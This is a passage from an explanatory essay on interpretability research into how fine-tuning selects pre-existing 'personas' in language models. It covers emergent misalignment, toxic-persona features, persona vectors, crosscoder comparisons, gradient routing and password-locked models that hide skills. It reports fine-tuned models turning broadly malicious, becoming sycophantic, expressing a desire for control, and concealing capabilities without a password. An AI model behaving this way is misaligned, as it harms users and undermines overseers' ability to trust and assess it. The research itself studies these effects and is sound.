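Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with code and extended it to eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer. They asked each copy 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

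Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment whatever the subject, and training on correct answers produced none. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the bad advice wasn't just undoing the model's safety training.

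The villain also appeared when the researchers gave the model no wrong answers to copy. They used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, which reasons in text before it answers, with a grader that gave higher scores to inaccurate answers. Unlike a written answer, a score conveys almost nothing about a character, so the villain's broader traits probably came from pre-training. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes named the part it was playing, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

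Reversing the change took far less data than producing it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on correct code, and after 120 examples only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice brought the figure down to 0.5%, but this model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on correct code. Fine-tuning can therefore restore a model's broad character without fully removing the narrow habit.

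So few examples are unlikely to dismantle a large new mechanism, but they might stop the model from using one. The quick recovery therefore doesn't show that the first round of training built no such mechanism.

### What changed inside GPT-4o

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations for a sample of its pre-training text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each feature, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of its answers became incoherent. This left ten features that made the original model misaligned when added and the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.

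The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in pre-training text mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a role. Its activation rose in every misaligned model, and the size of the change perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all the subjects tested. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

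When the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, without changing its weights, it answered like a comically evil villain. The model could therefore already play this character, which is good evidence that fine-tuning selected it.

The claim that fine-tuning created no new features is harder to support with this method. An autoencoder trained on the original model's activations can describe a fine-tuned model only in terms of features the original had. It would miss a new feature or spread it across several old ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports persona features with similar effects in four open-weight models and acknowledges the same limit.

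The misaligned models also didn't all play the same character. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the behaviour of any of them. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not give more false answers, whereas steering it with a satire feature made its answers less accurate. A model can therefore start getting facts wrong because it is playing a joking character, even if its knowledge is intact.

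### Trait directions that are older than the character

Researchers can also start from a trait and find its direction by subtracting average activations, as described earlier. They take the average over prompts that ask for the trait and subtract the average over prompts that ask the model to suppress it. They call the result a persona vector.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes training sets that gave models bad traits. One contained only maths problems with mistaken answers, yet models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more prone to make things up. A summary of the study reports that the personality changes correlated strongly with how far fine-tuning moved the model's activations along the corresponding vectors. Steering against the vectors after training reduced the unwanted traits. Marks and colleagues add that the "evil"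 vector breaks down into features for things like insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which are active on pre-training text that contains them.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains how training the weights can have the same effect as steering. Fine-tuning can add a constant vector b to the residual stream, whatever the prompt:

stream after fine-tuning = stream before + b

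If b equals αv, where v is the persona vector for "evil" and α is a number, the result is identical to steering with strength α. The paper gives the example of a model trained only to delete files that it should have kept. Moving along the evil direction makes all those deletions more likely at once, so it can be a simpler solution than learning when to delete each kind of file. The model then also gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to files.

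These directions form very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four traits through the training of two open models. Persona vectors were already present after 0.22% of OLMo-3's pre-training and at the earliest available Apertus checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through. Vectors taken from pre-training remained largely effective for steering the finished assistants. Post-training changed how the models expressed the traits but did not erase the directions.

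The default assistant seems to have a similar history. Marks and colleagues summarise research on the assistant axis, which measures distance from the assistant. The assistant lies close to helpful, professional human characters, and steering a model away from it makes the model respond as if it were not an AI. The same axis exists in models without post-training, where it represents helpful human characters. Emotional conversations can make a model drift away from the assistant end of the axis, so *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training ties models to that region only loosely.

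A direction for helpful humans is not quite a direction for an AI assistant, so post-training must at least have added that the character is an AI. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also points out that the Assistant-axis work tested no models given the kind of narrow fine-tuning Betley and colleagues used. Using the axis to explain emergent misalignment is therefore an extrapolation.

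### What post-training adds

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to find features that only the assistant has. It uses a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models together. Each feature has one activation shared by both models but a separate direction in each. If the base model doesn't use a feature, the feature's direction in that model should shrink towards zero length.

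The researchers score each feature by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

score = ½ × (1 + (length in chat − length in base) ÷ the longer of the two)

If both lengths are 1, the score is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If the length is 1 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model, the score is 0.975. Features that score above 0.9 count as specific to the chat model.

With the usual training method, the crosscoder found 3,176 such features, but most weren't specific to the chat model. That method penalises long directions, so it can shrink a base-model direction to zero even when the base model uses the concept. The researchers detected this by checking how well each supposedly new feature could help reconstruct the base model's activations. Training a crosscoder that instead limits how many features can be active at once largely removed the problem. According to Marks and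 colleagues, under 1% of the features in this study were specific to the chat model.

The remaining features respond to situations an assistant often faces, such as harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of them are active mostly on the tokens that mark the start and end of a user's message or the model's reply.

A small share of the features can still have a large effect. Minder and colleagues took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the chat model's contribution for a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much closer this brought the output to the chat model's own. For the better crosscoder, they split the 3,176 highest-scoring features into halves.

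| Features added to the base model's activations | Share of the gap closed near the start of a reply |
|---|---|
| All features | 78% |
| The half of the 3,176 most specific to the chat model | 50% |
| The other half | 6% |

About 1,600 features therefore account for most of what the crosscoder can explain about how a reply begins. Over whole replies, adding all the features closed only 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder missed mattered at least as much as the part it captured. The missing part could contain more assistant-specific machinery. But the method can't tell a new feature from an old one that has started to respond in new situations, so some of the features it identifies as specific to the chat model may be old ones.

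### The argument that training reuses personas

Marks and colleagues combine these findings in the persona selection model, their view that post-training refines one of the characters a network already simulates. On this view, each training example is evidence about that character. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic than competent and ethical, so training on such code strengthens the malicious and sarcastic traits in the assistant.

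Researchers can test this explanation. Writing insecure code is not a sign of malice when the user explicitly asks for it, and models trained on the same code, with the requests reworded to ask for it, did not become broadly misaligned. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example saying that the United States had 38 states.

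Such explanations are easy to find in hindsight. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the model had stayed friendly, one could have said it was playing a well-meaning but careless programmer. The bird-name result is less open to this objection, since few modern writers use archaic bird names.

Marks and colleagues also give reasons to expect reuse in general. A network that can simulate many people with different goals already has a flexible way of producing goal-directed behaviour. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in which the assistant behaves as some plausible person might, so refining an existing character is a simple way to fit the data. They also believe that training tends to adapt existing mechanisms rather than build new ones, and they compare this to the forelimbs of vertebrates, in which evolution adapted the same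 bones for different purposes. The race argument from earlier also supports reuse, because a pathway that is already strong learns faster than one that starts near zero.

One of their own experiments suggests that post-training affects more than the assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that offered it one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and had it continue the message from just before the result. When heads meant a probability question and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it leaned towards the result that led to the task the assistant preferred, while the model before post-training gave the two results about equal chances. A preference trained into the assistant had affected text in the user's voice, which would be surprising if the preference depended on circuits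 that only the assistant used.

They acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. Features that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, in which case researchers will mostly find the old ones. Post-training does create some features, since some appear only in chat models. Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour with no human characters to copy, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go from scratch, so much larger post-training runs could weaken the pattern. In early 2026 they wrote that their impression was that their model predicted behaviour no worse after a year of rapid growth in post-training.

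They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training builds a new mechanism that only chooses between existing characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, although no character has that goal.

### Directions that don't line up

*Persona Without Substrate* (Cheng, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model doesn't line up with the persona vector that researchers get from prompts, as it should if fine-tuning always worked like steering. Adding two persona vectors to the activations also follows different rules from fine-tuning a model on a blend of the two characters. When Cheng trained a model on a mixture of characters with opposing values, it moved towards the default assistant instead of ending up halfway between them. Cheng concludes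 that a direction found with prompts and one found after fine-tuning shouldn't count as the same thing until someone has measured how closely they match.

The mismatch weakens the reuse argument less than it seems to, because a measured shift can include more than the trait, as with the assertiveness directions earlier. Fine-tuning also changes a model's subject matter and style, so the total shift can point well away from the persona vector even if the model has moved along that vector just as steering would have moved it. The correlation in the persona-vector study depends only on the part of the shift along the vector, so it doesn't conflict with Cheng's result.

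The difference in how characters combine is harder to explain if fine-tuning only adds a steering vector, since adding αv should have the same effect whether a researcher or training adds it. One possible explanation is that training can also change how later layers respond to a direction, which adding a vector at run time can't do. Cheng's paper is a single-author preprint on two small models and needs replication. If the result replicates, we can't assume that findings about prompted characters apply to fine-tuned ones.

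*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found partial overlap between directions extracted from Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on flawed code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The directions for code and medicine shared a component but were not identical, and those for finance and sports overlapped least. A classifier could detect the misaligned persona even in the base model, with a score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. So some of the structure existed before post-training, but different training sets used different parts of it. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding of varied villains in GPT-4o.

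An earlier finding seems to show much closer agreement. Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared the directions in which different narrow training sets moved a model and found cosines above 0.8 in nearly every layer. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that all these models were light fine-tunes of one released model. They might agree because they had the same starting point. Soligo and colleagues also found the directions by comparing misaligned models with the original after fine-tuning, which can't show that the directions existed beforehand. To show that, they would have to fix a direction before fine-tuning and then check whether the model moves along it.

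Fine-tuning on the pre-training text behind a villainous persona also doesn't seem to be enough to make a model adopt it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* traced the relevant features to web documents about villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This fits the persona selection model, since an answer in a villain's voice is much stronger evidence about who is answering the user than a story about a villain is. The wording of the model-written text might also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

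### From traits to reasoning circuits

Nearly all of this evidence is about traits. It supports the view that fine-tuning usually gives a model a new manner or new values by strengthening directions that pre-training created. But a new character could reuse circuits from pre-training that other characters don't use. For example, pre-training could have built some planning circuits that only villains use, and fine-tuning on insecure code could then have activated them. Steering with the toxic persona feature would give the same results in that case as it would if all characters shared their planning circuits.

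*Where is the Mind?* proposes that persona vectors are "gateway features", which give access to many chains of inference already in the weights. If that is right, fine-tuning can make a model act like a villain without building the villain's reasoning, but this leaves open whether the assistant uses the same chains. Separate chains seem unlikely, because a villain who plans a robbery and a detective who works out how it happened need much the same knowledge and inferences.

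The tests in the GPT-4o study don't help much here, because the 44 questions measured malice and most needed little reasoning. The ablation test proposed earlier for the pirate and the assistant would also work for comparing the misaligned model with the original.

Berglund and colleagues (2023), as Marks and colleagues describe, fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin speaking, so the character must have used the model's existing ability to write German. This is good evidence that a new character can draw on existing abilities, at least when training only describes the character.

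The default assistant is a harder case, because post-training uses a very large number of examples. The chat-specific features that Minder and colleagues found mostly concern refusals and the format of a conversation, so they seem to affect how the assistant converses more than how it reasons. But the study covered one middle layer of a small model, and its test conversations weren't chosen to require planning. Even 1% of a network's features could include a planning circuit. Whether post-training builds one probably depends on what it rewards, and the experiments with insecure code and bad advice rewarded behaviour that the model could already produce.

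## Fine-tuning that adds, hides or confines a skill

If training ever gives one character a capability of its own, it will most likely be a skill the whole model lacked before, because no other character could already have been using the mechanism. But it is hard to be sure that a model lacked a skill, since fine-tuning can also bring out an ability that the model had after pre-training but didn't use.

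### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

Some developers believe that post-training teaches a model very little. Marks and colleagues illustrate this view with code. A pre-trained model has read good and bad code and often writes bad code because it is a likely continuation, so training it on good code mostly brings out an ability it already had. In support of this view, they cite a 2025 study in which Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn new ciphers unlike those common in pre-training text. They also cite a 2025 study that points the other way, in which Donoway and colleagues found that small pre-trained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

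Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell the two cases apart. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is the number of bits it would need to encode the right answer. They add up these losses and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

excess description length = (sum of the losses just before training on each example) − (number of examples × the finished model's loss on new examples)

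Suppose, with made-up numbers, that fine-tuning lowers the loss of two models from 4 bits per answer to 1. The first model already has the skill and needs one example to recognise the task. Its loss is 4 bits on that example and 1 bit on each of the next 99, for a total of 103. The fine-tuned model would total 100 on the same examples, so the excess is 3 bits. The second model has to learn the skill, and its loss falls steadily from 4 bits to 1 over 1,000 examples. Its total is about 2,500 bits, compared with 1,000 for the fine-tuned model, so the excess is about 1,500.

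*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing skill in real models took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example. The tasks included arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

The measure also distinguishes learning from memorising. If the training answers are random, the model can memorise them but does no better on new examples, so the excess is zero on average. A pirate character that memorised a set of routes would score near zero, and one that learned to plan would score much higher. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model also learns the format of the answers, usually early in training, and advise scoring only the answers themselves. For the pirate, that means scoring the route and ignoring the way it talks.

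*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters are far too few to hold a new reasoning circuit, so the improvement must come mostly from abilities already stored in the unchanged weights.

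### Chess as a skill to add

Small language models seem to have little chess ability for fine-tuning to bring out. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) tested this with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers placed before the input and adjusted by training while the model's weights stay fixed. A soft prompt can push the model into states that no written prompt could reach. In a model with 160 million parameters, a soft prompt of 1,024 tokens lowered the loss on chess from 2.40 to 0.91. A 70-million-parameter model stopped improving once the soft prompt reached about 512 tokens. But even the best model struggled to produce valid moves, which suggests these models had no significant hidden chess skill.

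If so, a prompt asking the model to play a grandmaster would do no better. The conclusion is not certain, because failing to bring out a skill doesn't prove it is missing. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have sometimes uncovered a model's latent abilities long after its release.

Changing the weights works much better. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned pre-trained models of 28 and 125 million parameters on 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples. The models learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems.

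But the skill they acquire may be narrow. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter network called KinGPT from scratch, using only chess positions paired with the best move. On 300 checkmate puzzles, the best version found a correct move in 84.6% of positions. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on many kinds of chess text, found one in 27.9% on its first try and 58.7% within ten tries. Tang argues that pattern-matching largely explains such scores, because a tiny network that can only solve chess puzzles beats models said to understand the game.

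Another version of KinGPT, trained on 54,681 positions from games between chess engines, found a correct move only 2.2% of the time and a legal one 28.3% of the time. The version trained only on puzzles scored 81.7%. Tang takes this difference as evidence that the kind of position in the training data matters most. But the puzzle version was trained on more than 240 times as many positions, so the amount of data could also explain the difference.

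Donoway and colleagues' chess models could therefore have learned many patterns rather than a way of looking ahead. Those patterns could probably belong to one character more easily than a general planner could, because the other characters would have less use for them.

### What changes in the circuit

A new skill could need new components, new connections between old components, or only stronger use of an existing circuit. Early studies mostly found that fine-tuning enhanced an existing circuit, for example by adding a few attention heads, but they looked at tasks the model could already do. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites one such study, by Prakash and colleagues (2024), on how models keep track of the things a text mentions.

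Models fine-tuned to stop using a skill also kept much of it. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes models trained to stop writing stories with a plot twist. Further training easily restored the ability. When the original fine-tuning used a low learning rate, the models' activations kept nearly all the information needed to identify the type of story.

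Wang and colleagues chose arithmetic tasks on which the models did badly. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B, the smallest of their three models, before and after fine-tuning. The last column shows its accuracy after fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains added ones, equal to about 0.11% of the original number.

| Task | Before | All weights trained | Small added set trained |
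|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% | 67.1% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% | 86.4% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100.0% | 84.1% |

The added set has about 1.6 million weights and recovered between 68% and 93% of the gain from full fine-tuning. In the study that counted parameters, tens of thousands were enough to recover 95%. The comparison is rough because one method may use its parameters more efficiently than the other, but it suggests that Pythia was learning at least part of the arithmetic.

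Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit at several points during fine-tuning, keeping the 5% of connections with the largest estimated effects. Between consecutive points, the share of connections that changed was two to three times the share of components that changed. The new connections were mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. When they gave extra trainable weights to the five layers whose connections had changed most, accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose five layers at random. The learning therefore seems to have happened where the connections changed.

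The stability of the components is less informative. Li and Subramani found that even unrelated tasks use many of the same heads and MLP blocks, so a new skill would probably use them too. A component can also change what it does while staying in the circuit.

Wang and colleagues then tested two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, which the model got right only 0.9% of the time before fine-tuning. They merged the circuits for the two one-step tasks, addition/subtraction and multiplication/division. The merged circuit and the two-step circuit had 69 of their 100 strongest connections in common. The two one-step circuits shared 51 of their top 100 with each other, so a large part of the overlap is common to arithmetic in general.

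A skill can be almost absent from a model's behaviour even though the model already has much of the circuitry for it. If developers trained a model to solve two-step problems only when playing a pirate, the pirate would probably still use the arithmetic connections that every character uses. At most, the part that joins the two steps would be specific to the pirate.

### Hiding a skill

Researchers have also trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that brief fine-tuning on a few good examples restored most of these skills to nearly their full level without the password. This implies that the skills had stayed in weights that the model could also use in other contexts.

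Even a large gap in test scores between characters can't establish that a skill belongs to only one of them, because a password-locked model would give similar answers. Quick recovery of the skill is also ambiguous, because the extra training might connect other contexts to a mechanism that only the password context had been using. But if other characters can start using a mechanism after a few examples, it was at most temporarily exclusive to one character.

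### Sending updates to chosen weights

Training can also be designed to keep a skill in one place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which weights learn from which examples. In ordinary training, the computer works backwards from the loss and calculates how much a small change in each part of the network would alter it. Gradient routing adds a mask to this calculation:

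gradient at a part = sum, over the parts it feeds into, of (mask × gradient at that later part × effect of this part on it)

If every mask is 1, this is ordinary training. A mask of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. Each example can have its own masks. The masks affect only learning, so the network computes its answer as usual.

Suppose two neurons output 0.7 and 0.4 when the pirate speaks in a training example, and their masks are 1 and 0. The next layer still receives 0.7 and 0.4, but the training step treats the 0.4 as a constant. The example therefore updates the weights that feed the first neuron but not those that feed the second.

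In their first test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. To check the separation, they trained a second decoder on only the half assigned to 5–9. It could reconstruct those digits but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

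They then used routing to remove an ability from a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The ability was writing stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. The procedure had three steps:

1. They added extra neurons to some layers.
2. They trained the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the forest stories, they lowered the learning rate for the original neurons, sometimes below zero, so that the extra neurons did most of the learning.
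3. They deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

With only some of the forest stories labelled, the method removed the ability better than every alternative tested, including retraining the model without the labelled stories. It also worked on a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

Routing did better than leaving the stories out because of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption, in which related learning gathers in the chosen region even when it isn't routed there. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed only the token "California" to one number in the residual stream, and afterwards that number was also strongly associated with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. The race argument suggests an explanation, since a region that already represents something useful would reduce the error on related examples before other weights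 had learned much.

These experiments show that a network can work with a skill confined to known weights, so characters could in principle have their own reasoning circuits. To confine a skill this way, however, developers have to decide what to separate before training begins and label at least some of the examples. They may also need to add neurons, and deleting those neurons afterwards harms the rest of the model enough to require repair. Some of that damage probably occurs because gradients from the other stories pass through the network unchanged and so train the extra neurons too.

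Confining a skill to one region of the network doesn't reserve it for one character, because the neurons there run whichever character is speaking. If developers confined a pirate character's training in planning to separate neurons, those neurons would also run when the assistant spoke, and the assistant could learn to rely on them. Reserving the skill for the pirate would require something more, such as a gate that turns those neurons off for other characters.

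An older design, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to Gururangan and colleagues (2021), does restrict access in this way. Each subject area in the training data gets its own expert module in every layer, and disabling one module leaves roughly the model that training without that subject would have produced. But the researchers built the gate themselves, as Saxe and colleagues did in their linear networks.

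Cloud and colleagues also trained a network by trial and error to move around a grid towards two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts. They routed the two behaviours to different modules, and ablating the ghost module steered the network towards diamonds, even when only 1% of the data was labelled. This is the closest of their experiments to two characters in one network, but preferring one kind of square is more like a trait than a capability.

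### What the need for engineering implies

Cloud and colleagues used a special method to separate skills, but this is weak evidence that ordinary training doesn't separate them. They wanted each skill in a place they had chosen, and they would have needed a method for that even if ordinary training often separated skills in unpredictable places.

The digit experiment provides better evidence. Cloud and colleagues report that a network trained in the ordinary way on only half of the digits could also reconstruct the other half with low error. It had learned something like strokes and curves, which all digits share. Skills that use the same parts, such as planning a sea route and planning a road trip, would probably spread between characters in a similar way. A cipher or a game with unfamiliar rules would have less in common with other skills, so its spread is harder to predict.

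### Whether a skill leaks to other characters

Nobody appears to have taught a language model a new skill under one character and then tested whether its other characters gained it too. Zhao and colleagues came closest, but they taught habits, such as mentioning goblins, rather than skills.

Marks and colleagues describe how models behave outside the chat format in which nearly all post-training takes place. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a file from a programming tool instead of writing a poem. They say that such continuations usually resemble those of pre-trained models, which suggests that much of what post-training teaches takes effect only in conversations. Exceptions include the coin flips described earlier and a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject when it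 received the start of a set of dangerous instructions outside a conversation.

These observations are about what a model tends to write. The model that didn't write a poem about cats could certainly have written one, so its behaviour outside the chat doesn't show where its skills are.

A direct test would use a skill that the model almost certainly lacks, such as a board game invented for the experiment. Researchers would teach it only while the model spoke as the pirate, then measure how much information the assistant needed to reach the same level. A control copy of the model, in which the pirate had learned something unrelated, would show how much the assistant needs when it starts with nothing. The results might look like this, with made-up numbers:

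| Assistant's starting performance | Bits it needs to match the pirate | Bits the control needs | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the pirate | 0 | 1,500 | The skill spread to the assistant |
| Poor | 3 | 1,500 | The model has the skill but selection keeps the assistant from using it |
| Poor | 600 | 1,500 | The assistant can use some of what the pirate learned |
| Poor | 1,500 | 1,500 | The assistant gains nothing from what the pirate learned |

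The result in the last row would be the first good sign that a character has its own reasoning circuits. Researchers could then look for a double dissociation in a copy of the model whose assistant had also learned the game. For the second row, the same test would probably show that both characters use one mechanism.

### When a character would come to own a skill

A character most plausibly has its own circuit for a skill when the skill is absent from pre-training, fine-tuning teaches it only in that character's context, and the fine-tuning lasts long enough to build a general mechanism.

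The first condition requires the skill's parts to be missing as well. The two-step arithmetic problems show that a model can already have much of what a task requires and still fail at it almost every time. Few verbal skills are likely to meet this condition, because pre-training text contains so many examples of people planning and reasoning. Marks and colleagues suggest that post-training might not be able to adapt existing characters to some unusual tasks, such as working with industrial sensor readings or genomic data, or running equipment in hundreds of factories at once.

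Teaching a skill in only one character's context doesn't confine the mechanism to that character, though it does keep the other characters' examples from strengthening a shared one. If the pirate learns a game and the assistant never sees it, no training example penalises the assistant for using the same weights. In the four-layer transformer described earlier, a gate formed only when retrieval was harmful in some contexts. By the same reasoning, a skill is more likely to be confined to one character if training also penalises the others for using it, as when a password-locked model is trained to fail without the password.

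A character's context also has to produce different activations inside the network. If a pirate and an assistant work on the same board position, most of the activations that represent it may be identical, and weights that learn to respond to them for one character will respond for both. A one-line system prompt is unlikely to change those activations much. A character with its own notation or kind of input would be easier to separate.

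The third condition depends on how many parts the skill has. Donoway and colleagues compare learning such a skill to collecting a full set of coupons. If a skill has n equally common parts and each example teaches one of them at random, the learner needs about

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

examples before it has seen every part. For 100 parts, that is about 519 examples. This is only the minimum needed to see each part once, and a model usually needs many more to learn a part well. With too few examples, the cheapest solution may be to memorise them, as the circuit-efficiency argument predicts for rare characters.

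Mixing characters together during training slows this down, as the race argument predicts for rare characters. Donoway and colleagues make a similar point in terms of bits. If a rule saves 2 bits on each of the pirate's lines, and the pirate speaks 1% of the lines, the rule saves an average of 0.02 bits per line across all lines. Fine-tuning on the pirate alone removes this dilution, so a character is much more likely to develop its own mechanism this way than in pre-training.

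The default assistant comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because post-training mostly focuses on that character. Any new skills models learn from larger post-training runs would at first appear only in the assistant's context.

Even so, the assistant's skills would probably extend to many characters that users create with a prompt. Danilov and colleagues found that such characters keep some of the assistant's features, while characters in stories keep very few. A pirate in a system prompt would then be able to use a skill the assistant learned in post-training, while a pirate in a novel the model is continuing might not. Comparing the two pirates on such a skill would be one way to look for ownership in existing models.
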